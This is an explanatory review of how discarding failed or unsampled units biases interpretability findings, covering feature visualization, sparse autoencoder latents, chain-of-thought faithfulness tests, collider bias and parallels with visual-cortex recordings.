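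Na and colleagues labeled these units but kept them, and their main measure of how selectively units respond to their concepts is an average over all units. Among the failures they examined, one unit's top sentences contained many commas, which the method could not find because it considered only words, phrases and parts of words. Another unit had no visible pattern, and the researchers suggest that such units may be "dead", by which they mean insensitive to any concept rather than never active. The label "non-interpretable" therefore covers both units whose pattern the method missed and units that may respond to no concept.

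A failed search is harder to notice when its score is itself the measurement. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) investigated whether a network contains groups of neurons that work together on a subtask. They clustered the neurons based on either the weights between them or how similarly they activate. For each cluster within a layer, they searched for an image that strongly activates all of its neurons. They reasoned that if a single image can do this, the neurons probably respond to related features, so a high score indicates a coherent cluster.

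They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters of one neuron and clusters that contained a whole layer did not enter the comparison. If x is the cluster's score and μ is the average score of the random groups, their effect measure is

2x / (x + μ)

A value above 1 means the cluster scored higher than the random groups. For a network trained on small images from CIFAR-10, clusters based on activations within each layer averaged 1.38, which corresponds to a score about 2.2 times the random average. For two larger networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, the averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.10.

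Suppose the best image for a cluster would score 10, while the random groups average 8. The effect measure should be 20/18, or 1.11. If the search stalls at 6, the measure falls to 12/14, or 0.86, and a coherent cluster looks less coherent than a random group. A failure on the random groups instead makes the cluster look more coherent. The published method uses a single search of 100 steps, with no mention of restarts or a check for failure.

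Hod and colleagues do not discuss failed searches, and their results do not prove that any occurred. If searches failed equally often for clusters and random groups, the failures would mostly add noise. But the neurons in a cluster may be easier to activate together because their gradients point in similar directions. The score would then measure both how easy the search is and how high the true maximum is.

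When the researchers used weights to cluster the whole CIFAR-10 network, an unusually large number of clusters scored near the top of their comparison groups, yet the average effect measure was only 0.87. The researchers explain this kind of pattern by saying that the algorithm finds some specialized clusters, but the typical cluster is not specialized. Failed searches could also have produced some of the low scores.

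The paper's tables also have gaps. For ResNet18, they show how removing each cluster affects accuracy, but the visualization results are blank. The paper gives no reason. The searches may have failed, but limited time or computing power could equally explain the blanks, since VGG-19 has visualization results but no removal results. The appendix lists ResNet-50 among the networks studied, but none of the tables include it.

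### Units that nobody samples

Most studies with human participants can test only a small share of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They aimed instead for 84 random units per network. A statistical calculation had given 86, but they chose 84 because it divided evenly among participants who each completed 40 trials. The published total is 767 units, slightly more than nine times 84.

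They drew a layer at random first and then a unit from that layer, because image networks usually have more units in later layers. The result therefore describes an average layer better than an average unit. In a network with one layer of 64 units and another of 512, each layer supplies half the sample on average, so a unit in the smaller layer is eight times as likely to be chosen as one in the larger layer.

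The researchers did not sample from every layer. They left out the first convolutional layers because people can inspect those filters directly. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only the last layers of each block, to match earlier studies. In the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they used only one type of layer.

The vision transformers also have no results for synthetic images, so the comparison between synthetic images and photographs covers seven of the nine networks. The standard search produced incoherent pictures, and the researchers rejected an existing alternative because it added so much noise that it was in effect a random search. They disclose this, but the omission keeps a known failure of feature visualization from lowering its average score.

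Colin and colleagues selected latents by their importance instead of at random. They took one image from each of 559 broad categories and chose the three latents that contributed most to the network's prediction for that image. This gave 1,677 trials per network, but the same latent could appear several times, so the number of different latents ranged from 545 for CLIP (7% of its dictionary) to 1,305 for ViT-B (17%).

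This rule suits the study's purpose of comparing the latents that different networks use on the same images, but we can't infer from it how interpretable the other 83% to 93% are. Latents that contribute a little to many predictions, or a lot to a few unusual images, were unlikely to be selected.

To choose latents for participants to describe in words, the researchers ranked them by how accurately people could point to where each one was active in a new image. They then sampled equally from every tenth of the ranking, taking about 300 latents per network, so the hardest latents stayed in the sample. For the pointing task, they also tested the effect of keeping only latents that reappeared when they trained a second sparse autoencoder. This removed between 16% and 50% of the latents but changed the median score by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so removing many units doesn't always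 change the result much.

A small random sample can give a close estimate of the average. In a pilot study with 80 neurons from the network DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found an average score of 0.556. Random subsets of 30 neurons typically came within about 0.014 of that value, and subsets of 60 within about 0.006. A larger sample reduces this random error, but it can't correct for units that the selection rule excludes.

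### Are the published examples cherry-picked?

Critics often say that interpretability papers show only their most impressive units. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a related argument by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) that researchers should test falsifiable hypotheses and not only produce explanations that look convincing.

In their medical study, O'Neill and colleagues list ten latents from their own sparse autoencoder, including ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. They also list nine from GemmaScope, a general-purpose collection, including ones for the words "often" and "used". The explanations for all 19 scored above 0.9 out of 1, but the researchers don't explain how they chose these latents. The contrast supports their claim that medical training gives more specific latents, but a different choice from the same dictionaries might have weakened the contrast. Their comparison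 of scores across many latents is better evidence, although it too covers only latents with at least 250 examples.

Selected examples are enough to support some claims. For example, one well-tested latent for mononucleosis shows that such latents exist. But selection is a serious problem when a paper uses a few examples to suggest what most units are like.

Researchers can reply that many papers now publish far more than a few hand-picked examples. Anthropic released an online browser of latents with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrated each network's visualizations with three randomly chosen units, and released the images and responses for all 767 units, including responses that had failed their quality checks. Paulo and Belrose reported low scores along with high ones. They tested 56 latents by asking people to find the odd text out, which guessing would get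 right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time on average, but less than 30% of the time for one latent in seven.

These practices address the criticism only for the units that reach the gallery or the sample. If a study removes rare latents before drawing a random sample, the sample can't include them, and a gallery with one image per unit leaves out the failed attempts. Even readers with access to everything have to rely on someone's rule for choosing what to look at, because looking through a dictionary of 16 million latents at ten seconds each would take one person about five years without a break.

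## How does leaving out failures bias a conclusion?

The size of the selection bias depends on how many units fail and how strongly failure is related to the property the study measures.

### The size of the bias

Let Y be the property a study measures, and let R be 1 if the study retains a unit and 0 if it drops it. E[Y] is the average of Y over all units, and P(R = 1) is the share of units retained. For a yes-or-no property, Y is 1 or 0, and its average is the share of units that have the property.

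Multiplying Y by R sets the dropped units to zero and leaves the others alone, so the average of the retained units is

E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1)

Subtracting the true average gives the bias:

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = (E[YR] − E[Y] × P(R = 1)) / P(R = 1) = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

The covariance Cov(Y, R) is positive if units with a high Y are more likely to stay in the study and negative if they are less likely to. The bias is zero if the study drops nothing or if the retained and dropped units have the same average Y.

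Suppose 400 of network A's 1,000 units are specialized, meaning they respond mainly to one kind of input. A method succeeds on 90% of the specialized units and 50% of the rest, and the researcher drops the failures. That leaves 360 specialized units and 300 others, so 54.5% of the remaining 660 units are specialized, compared with 40% of the full network. In the formula, E[YR] is 0.36 and E[Y] × P(R = 1) is 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.264. The covariance is therefore 0.096, and the bias is 0.096/0.66, or 14.5 percentage points.

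Network B also has 1,000 units, 400 of them specialized, but the method succeeds on 90% of the specialized units and 85% of the rest. It retains 360 + 510 = 870 units, of which 41.4% are specialized. In both networks 40% of units are specialized, but the retained units make the networks appear 13 points apart. Even if 45% of network B's units were specialized, the method would show 46.4%, and B would still look less specialized than A.

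For a yes-or-no property, the bias depends on the ratio of the method's success rates on units with and without the property. In network A, specialized units are 1.8 times as likely to be kept (0.9/0.5). If the method succeeded on only 9% of specialized units and 5% of the others, just 66 units would remain, but the estimate would still be 54.5%. A method that succeeded on half of each group would lose 500 units and still give the correct estimate of 40%.

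Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same formula for any split into recorded and unrecorded cases, and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. Meng also rewrites it as a product:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and R, f is the share retained and σ is the standard deviation of Y. For network A, the bias is 0.41 × 0.72 × 0.49, or about 0.145 again. The formula doesn't include the number of units, so a network with a million units in the same proportions would have the same bias. The error from using the 660 retained units is about the same size as the typical error from a random sample of 11 units.

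When the retained share is small, even a tiny correlation between what is measured and what is retained matters. Meng used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A study of a dictionary with millions of latents could likewise report a precise but wrong average.

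Retention rates differ between methods in interpretability studies. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder and counted the latents that activated above a threshold of 15 in at least four contexts. Of 16,384 latents, 5,319 passed for the paper's own method, 2,916 for TopK and 2,784 for RouteSAE. GPT-4o then rated 100 random latents per method from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.44, 4.15 and 4.25, respectively.

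Those samples probably came from the latents that passed the filter. If so, the ratings describe about a third of one dictionary and a sixth of the other two. If the filter removed mostly latents that are hard to interpret, the stricter selection helped the competitors, and the new method's lead is larger than it looks. If it removed mostly clear latents, the lead is smaller than it looks. The direction of the bias is unknown without ratings for latents that failed the filter.

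*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that latents that reappeared in more training runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some that appeared only once also scored well. Keeping only reproducible latents could therefore raise the average score, though Colin and colleagues found little change when they tried such a rule on image networks.

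### Are the failures random?

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when researchers can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three types of missing data, which *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains in plain terms. The names are confusing, and *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that statisticians had used them inconsistently. It also points out that Rubin's paper never mentioned "missing completely at random".

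Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every unit has the same chance of being missing. For example, a computer crash might destroy the results for a random tenth of the units. Dropping those units makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it.

In activation maximization, failures caused by an unlucky starting image, as in the toy functions of Linse and colleagues, are completely random only if every unit is equally likely to get an unlucky start. A unit that responds to very few patterns is more likely to be inactive on random noise, so searches for specialized units might stall more often. If 40% of network A's units were specialized, and the method succeeded on 50% of those and 90% of the rest, only 27% of the retained units would be specialized.

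Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of being missing depends only on traits the researcher has recorded. Among units with the same recorded traits, it doesn't depend on the missing value. Suppose a search works better in early layers than in late ones, but within each layer it works equally well on specialized and other units:

| Layer | Units | Specialized | Success rate | Retained | Specialized among retained |
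|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 500 | 100 (20%) | 90% | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Late | 500 | 300 (60%) | 50% | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 70% | 700 | 240 (34%) |

The overall figure is wrong because early layers make up too much of the retained sample. The figure for each layer is still correct, so giving the two layers equal weight recovers the true 40%.

This works only if some units of every kind remain. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether latents that stop activating when a prompt gains an adjective are less interpretable than latents that stay active. The test needs a separate set of examples, so the researchers dropped latents that had no activations left after they masked the strongest ones. They stored extra candidates so that up to 100 latents per group would remain. We know exactly why each latent is missing, but no latent of the dropped kind has a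 score. The extra candidates restore the sample size but add no information about that kind of latent.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, even among units with the same recorded traits. This happens if a researcher measuring interpretability drops images that look meaningless. It also happens in network A if all 1,000 units are in one layer and have the same recorded traits.

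The researcher can't detect this bias from the retained data alone. The researcher sees 360 specialized units, 300 others and 340 failures. In the example, 40 of the failures are specialized, but these counts would be the same if 185 were, and then the retained share of 54.5% would be correct. Without more information, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

Researchers can test whether failures depend on something they recorded. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) studied how emotional wording affects language models' decisions. Between 0% and 18.5% of responses were missing, depending on the model, and for two of the eight models the missing share differed significantly between emotional and neutral prompts. Such tests can't show whether the missing responses would have contained different decisions from the recorded ones.

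### Correlations that selection creates

Dropping failures can also make two unrelated traits look related. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but if the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether units that are active on random noise are less specialized. A network has 100 units with each combination of the two traits, so the traits are unrelated. Both traits help the search. It succeeds on 20% of units with neither trait, 50% of units with one and 80% of units with both:

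| | Active on noise | Inactive on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized units retained | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Other units retained | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share specialized among retained | 62% | 71% |

Units that are active on noise look less specialized only because the failures were dropped, but the researcher might attribute this pattern to how the network works.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, calculate the size of this effect. They use the odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 for unrelated traits. For two yes-or-no traits, their result means that selection multiplies the odds ratio by

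(success rate with both × success rate with neither) / (success rate with only the first × success rate with only the second)

In the example, this factor is (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64, which creates a negative association. If each trait instead doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40% with one trait and 80% with both, the factor would be 1. No association would appear, but the share of specialized units would still be 67% instead of 50%. If one trait alone didn't help, and the success rate was 20% for units with one trait or neither and 80% for units with both, the factor would be 4 and the association would be positive.

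Large samples make small false associations look certain. Munafò and colleagues simulated studies that recruited about 500,000 people from a population of 9 million, where participation depended on two of the variables. In one set of 100 simulations, the false association had an average coefficient of only −0.006, yet none of the 95% confidence intervals included the true value of zero.

### Keeping only correct answers

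The same bias arises in research on whether the reasoning a language model writes before answering is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. One test changes a step in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match. Some researchers analyze only questions that the model originally answered correctly.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what this restriction does. They gave models arithmetic problems made of several linked steps. They then changed one intermediate value and asked each model to solve the altered problem. A program computed the right answer to both versions, so they could score every problem, including those the model had first answered wrongly. For the language model GLM-5.3, the results on 1,000 problems were:

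| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answer correct | 299 | 208 |
| Altered answer wrong | 216 | 277 |

Pan and Pan count a correct answer to the altered problem as faithful. By this measure, 507 of all 1,000 answers (50.7%) are faithful, compared with 299 of the 515 (58.1%) for problems with a correct original answer. The bias formula gives the same 7.4-point gap, since the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074.

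All four models that made mistakes on the original problems had positive gaps, from 1.6 to 7.4 points, and two of the gaps were statistically significant. Two other models answered every original problem correctly, so the restriction removed nothing and their gaps were zero.

Part of the reason is that correct answers come more often from easy problems. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of editable steps accounted for 43% of the gap. The rest of the gap remained among problems with the same number of steps, so the omitted cases are not missing at random even after accounting for step count.

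These results are good evidence of selection bias but weaker evidence about faithfulness. The models solved each altered problem as a separate task, so the test partly measures arithmetic skill. A model that solves one version is naturally more likely to solve the other.

Pan and Pan also show that counting only correct answers can reverse a ranking. In their hypothetical example, one model is faithful 45% of the time and another 70%, but on correct answers alone they score 50% and 31%. The example assumes that the models can also reach correct answers through shortcuts that bypass their stated reasoning. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main experiments, so the reversal is mathematically possible, but they did not observe it.

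### Accurate scores that a filter makes inaccurate

Selection can also distort the relationship between a score and what it predicts. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Microsoft's search advertising. A model scores each ad by its estimated probability of being relevant to a search. If the scores are calibrated, 60% of the ads with a score of 0.6 are relevant. Filters then remove some ads before the rest compete in an auction.

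Somani and colleagues split the average error after filtering into three parts. The same split applies to an automated judge that predicts whether people would find a latent interpretable:

- **Inherited error** is the judge's average error on all latents, before anyone drops any.
- **Composition shift** arises when the retained latents have a different mix of scores. If the judge is too generous at high scores and the filter keeps mostly high-scoring latents, the average error grows.
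- **Residual shift** arises among latents with the same score, when the filter favors those that are better or worse than their score suggests.

Residual shift can affect even a perfectly calibrated score. Somani and colleagues describe 1,000 candidates with a score of about 0.10, of which 100 are relevant. A filter that uses extra information keeps 200 candidates, 40 of them relevant. The score still predicts 10%, but 20% of the retained candidates are relevant. The bias formula applies here too, with a covariance of 0.02 and a retained share of 0.2.

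In the advertising system, the filters had the opposite effect. Retained ads were less relevant than their scores predicted, by 7.3 points in one region and 7.8 in another. Residual shift accounted for 7.5 and 7.0 points, respectively, and the other two parts of the error were small. Testing the model on all the ads would have missed nearly all of it.

A calibrated score stays calibrated after filtering if the filter uses only the score and chance, or only information the score already fully accounts for, but the average score can still change. If researchers keep only latents that a calibrated judge scores above 0.8, the scores stay calibrated for those latents, but their average is a poor estimate of the average for the whole dictionary.

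### The case for discarding failures

The main argument for discarding failed runs is that a failed run produces no measurement. Recording a stalled search as "not specialized" puts an invented value into the data. Meng notes that the bias formula applies only when the recorded values can be trusted, so it doesn't cover this kind of error.

The table compares the two approaches for a network in which 40% of the units are specialized:

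| Success on specialized units | Success on other units | Result if failures are dropped | Result if failures count as "not specialized" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 54.5% | 36.0% |
| 90% | 85% | 41.4% | 36.0% |
| 66% | 66% | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 27.0% | 20.0% |

Dropping failures gives the right figure if failure is unrelated to specialization, but otherwise the figure can be too high or too low. Counting failures as "not specialized" gives too low a figure whenever any specialized unit fails, but that figure can still be closer to the truth than the one from dropping failures, as in the top row.

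When failures are few, leaving them out may hardly change the result. Pan and Pan counted missing and unreadable responses as unfaithful, which affected 72 of the 1,000 problems for GLM-5.3. Dropping them instead changed the gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points.

Discarding failures can also be defended by limiting the claim to the retained units. For example, 54.5% of the 660 units on which the method succeeded in network A are specialized. That claim has no selection bias if the measurements are correct and it stays limited to those units. But dropping blank images doesn't remove misleading images that look fine. The units on which the search succeeded are also an odd group to draw conclusions about, since the group can change with the step size or the amount of blur.

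Comparisons need more care because two accurate statements about retained units can still give a false impression of two networks, as with A and B. When researchers compare methods on the same cases, they can restrict the comparison to cases where every method worked. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares ways of predicting how long it takes for an event to occur, includes such a check. The failures in that benchmark were concentrated in particular methods, which ran out of time or memory or hit numerical errors. The restriction gives every method the same datasets, but the results then apply only to datasets that all the methods could handle. Researchers can't use this check to compare two different networks, because the networks don't share units.

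Like hand-picked examples, retained units can show that something exists, but not that it is absent from the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The finding may be correct for those 1,000 latents, but deception could come from unexamined latents with harmless-sounding descriptions.

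## Has leaving units out changed a finding?

The most direct test would be to recover units whose visualizations failed, using a better method, and compare a study's results with and without them. None of the following studies does this. Some recovered latents that other researchers had dismissed, and some changed the sample and got a different result. They show that omissions can matter, but they don't measure the size of the bias from discarding failed visualizations.

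### Finding inputs for dead latents

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested whether latents listed as dead really have no activating inputs. In some sparse autoencoders for Google's language model Gemma-2, up to 29% of the latents counted as dead.

Their approach starts from a latent's effect on the model's output, so it doesn't need an activating input. Each latent adds a direction to the model's activations. One method multiplies this direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other holds the latent at a high activation while the model processes 32 short texts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. A latent's effect on the output can reveal something that its activating inputs don't. For example,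 one latent activated mainly on sentences about business competition but pushed the model toward writing about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents that the online database Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each one, a language model wrote 150 sentences that seemed likely to activate it, and a program combined the listed tokens at random into 1,450 sequences. A latent counted as revived if any of these 1,600 texts activated it.

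Of the 576 latents (31%) that activated, 491 came from the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, and 85 came from MLP layers, which process each token separately. The paper gives revival rates of 62% for the residual stream and 9.1% for MLP layers. It also describes an even split of the tested latents between the two, which would make the residual-stream rate 53%, so the 62% probably refers to a smaller total. Reviving 31% of an autoencoder's dead latents would reduce a dead share of 29% to 20%.

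It is less clear that the revived latents mean anything. A text containing only the marker that opens every text and one token from the list was enough to activate 423 of them (73%). Real texts rarely begin with most of these tokens, so some latents may have responded to the odd position and not to the token's meaning. Only 70 latents (12%) activated on one of the written sentences. We would also need to know how many latents random tokens can revive before crediting the descriptions.

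The recovery method has its own selection problem, because it describes latents with tokens and so may miss a latent that tracks something hard to put into words, such as position in the text. It also described MLP latents less well. When a language model had to pick which of three sets of texts matched a description, the best scores were about 66% for residual latents and 45% to 50% for MLP latents, compared with 33% for guessing. The low revival rate for MLP latents may therefore partly reflect poorer descriptions.

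The experiment shows that a "dead" label can result from searching the wrong texts. It did not use activation maximization, so it does not estimate how many blank visualizations come from working units.

### Latents that only one training run finds

A unit can also be missing before anyone applies a retention rule. Training a sparse autoencoder is a nonconvex problem, so different starting points can produce different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 latents, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

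They paired each latent with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder. A latent counted as shared if its directions for reading and writing activations both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's, where 1 means the same direction. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. With 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine training runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

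A study that kept only shared latents would therefore drop 58% of them in the first case and 70% in the second. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but the rule would also remove some clear ones. One latent with no counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it doesn't show how common such latents are. The latents that activated least often were also the least likely to reappear, so a rule based on reproducibility would remove some of the same latents as a minimum activation count.

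These results make it risky to infer from one autoencoder that a network lacks a feature, since another run might find it. But a missing latent doesn't necessarily mean the search failed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a network's activations, and that a complete list of features may not exist.

### A null result that depended on the sample

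Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether stable latents are easier to interpret and got different answers from different samples. If they are easier, evaluating them first could save money. The study used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents for Boltz-1, a neural network that predicts protein structure. It measured each latent's stability as its average similarity to its counterparts in two other training runs.

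An initial comparison of the most and least stable latents, matched by how often they activated, showed no difference. But the matching had put both groups among the frequently active latents, almost none of which have a clear meaning. If only 2% of these latents are clear, two groups of 50 will contain about one clear latent each, which leaves almost nothing for the comparison to detect.

A broader sample did show a link between stability and interpretability, partly because latents that detect a single amino acid tend to be both stable and easy to interpret. Differences between concept types similarly raised the correlation in a check against known biological concepts. Across 735 latents that were the best match for a concept in their layer, stability had a correlation of 0.51 with the quality of the match, but within any one type of concept the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

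For their final design, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and 141 passed a screening step. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then took the odd-one-out test on each latent, using protein fragments instead of texts. A latent passed this test if the model was right at least half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

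| | Latents tested | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| Unstable | 124 | 8 | 6.5% |

Stable latents were now eight times as likely to pass. The researchers warn that they chose this range partly because they already knew stability helped there, so the ratio may not hold for the whole dictionary.

In the comparison with biological annotations, which needs no language model, the link between stability and matching a known concept depended on how active the latents were. Between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activity in each layer, the share of latents that matched a known concept was 1.72 times as high among stable latents as among all latents. In the most active fifth, stability made no difference. A study of only the most active latents would have correctly found no link there, but it would have been wrong to extend that result to the rest.

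### What the stability filter removed

A researcher who used stability as a filter would evaluate 17 latents instead of 141 and still find nine of the 17 that pass. But those nine are not typical of the 17. Some latents respond to an amino acid in many places, strongly or weakly. Others respond to it only in a particular context, for example to a histidine that helps hold a zinc ion in place. Jedryszek and Crook list all 17 latents, so it is possible to compare the results with and without the filter:

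| | All 17 latents that passed | The 9 stable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Respond only in particular contexts | 10 (59%) | 3 (33%) |
| Detect a functional site in a protein | 5 (29%) | 1 (11%) |
| Description's context confirmed | 11 of 16 (69%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The last row covers descriptions written by a language model, such as "zinc coordination". The researchers checked whether each latent favored the context its description named, but one latent's description named no context.

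The typical interpretable latent seems to be a general amino acid detector when the filter is applied, but most depend on context without it. The filter also makes the descriptions look less accurate. One of the latents it removed responds to a histidine in a three-amino-acid pattern found in enzymes called kinases. This latent activated on nine of the 23 examples of the pattern in the data, and its activations on histidines fell on the pattern 114 times as often as expected by chance.

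This comes close to a direct measurement of selection bias, because the same researchers evaluated both the retained and the removed latents. But the numbers are small. Two of the four unconfirmed descriptions among the stable latents had too few examples for a good test, and the researchers found only weak statistical evidence (p = 0.05) that the filter favors general detectors. The filter also selects for reproducibility, so we can't infer from this result which latents would be removed because their visualizations failed. Removing those latents may change which kinds remain even where it hardly changes the median score, as in Colin and colleagues' image networks.

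The 17 latents may be a biased selection. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted got 36.3% of the trials right, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%. Of the 111 latents with enough data but no dominant amino acid, only one passed. A latent that responds to a shape shared by many amino acids would probably fail this test and be recorded as uninterpretable.

In an earlier pilot of the test, the judge scored close to chance on every latent, which made the researchers suspicious. They tried it on 20 latents that each detect a known amino acid, and it was right only 17% of the time. The test had failed because the judge's answer was limited to 16 tokens and the program reading it expected a bare number. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97%.

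The failure also depended on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 86% under the tight limit because it tended to reply with just the number. If the researchers had trusted the pilot, they would have reported that even the clearest latents had no recognizable pattern. This silent failure would have changed a finding, although it occurred in the evaluation and not in a search for an input.

### Are units that are hard to interpret unimportant?

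Leaving out units that are hard to interpret would do less harm if networks hardly used them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a related idea, that units which respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

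A unit that averages 8 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. The researchers measured each unit's importance by deleting it (holding its activation at zero) and recording how much worse the network performed on test images.

In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a larger image collection, selective units were no more important than the rest. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that also counts partial information about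 many classes.

A study that kept only the most selective units would therefore leave out many that the network relies on at least as much as the ones it kept. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or using activation maximization to find the input that most activates a unit, may be misleading.

But a unit with low class selectivity can still be easy to interpret. A unit that detects vertical edges, for example, gets a low score because it responds to many classes. Morcos and colleagues neither measured selectivity for features such as edges nor visualized the units. Their results undermine the assumption that unselective units are unimportant, but don't show that units with failed visualizations are important.

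Counting dead units can reverse the sign of the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by deleting it. Morcos and colleagues give dead units a selectivity of 0, and deleting one does no damage. Suppose four working units have selectivities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and deleting them raises the error by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The rank correlation is −1. With four dead units in the sample, each scoring 0 on both measures, it becomes +0.73. This may not have affected the published figures for image networks, because Morcos and colleagues mention dead units only in networks trained without batch normalization, which their main image networks used.

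Whether a unit seems important also depends on how importance is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that deleting one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but shows that it can badly damage accuracy on a few classes. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on 10 of 1,000 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would probably consider the unit unimportant.

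Some units do seem dispensable. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all. But deleting units one at a time can underestimate a unit's importance if another unit does the same job, as with the two dogs in the mask example. The measured damage also depends on the replacement value. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero.

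These experiments give no general reason to treat hard-to-interpret units as unimportant. Zhang and Wang found that the latents that contributed most in language models were harder to interpret. Before excluding a unit from an analysis as unused, a researcher can test whether the network uses it by deleting it, even if its visualization failed.

### Neurons that experimenters missed

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem long before anyone visualized artificial networks. Much of what they knew about the primary visual cortex (V1) came from recording one neuron at a time while showing an animal simple images such as bars and gratings. The resulting standard model treats a neuron as a filter that takes a weighted sum of the light and dark areas of the image, followed by a few simple adjustments.

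In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, slides made around 2004 for a book chapter written with Field, Olshausen estimated how many neurons this approach missed. About 5% to 10% had electrical signals too small to pick up, another 5% to 10% did not respond to the images, and 50% to 60% fired too rarely. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen thought 40% was a generous estimate of the share of the population that had been sampled adequately. Biased sampling was the first of five problems on the list, so the missing 60% is a different figure from the 85% in the title.

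Olshausen used an exponential distribution to show what happens when experimenters miss neurons that rarely fire. In such a distribution, most neurons fire slowly and a few fire much faster. If the average rate is m and experimenters notice only neurons that fire faster than t, then

share recorded = e^(−t/m)

average rate among recorded neurons = m + t

If neurons fire an average of 1 spike per second and experimenters record only those above a threshold of 1 spike per second, they capture 37% of the neurons and measure an average of 2 spikes per second, twice the true value.

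Some of these problems carry over to artificial networks better than others. The problem of small electrical signals has no counterpart, because a program can read every unit. Neurons that rarely fire resemble latents that fall below a minimum activation count. Neurons that don't respond to the test images resemble units for which a search finds nothing, and in both cases the right input may not have been tried. Nobody can try every image, since there are 2³⁸⁴ possible images even at 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray.

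Olshausen's percentages were rough estimates, so later researchers tried to record neurons without choosing them by their responses. In *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) used 32-channel probes to record neurons in all layers of the cortex at once while showing natural movies. They kept every cell they recorded. Some behaved as the standard model predicts, some had more complex responses, and some fired robustly but did not respond to the movies at all. An experimenter searching for cells that respond to bars would probably have missed many of the last group.

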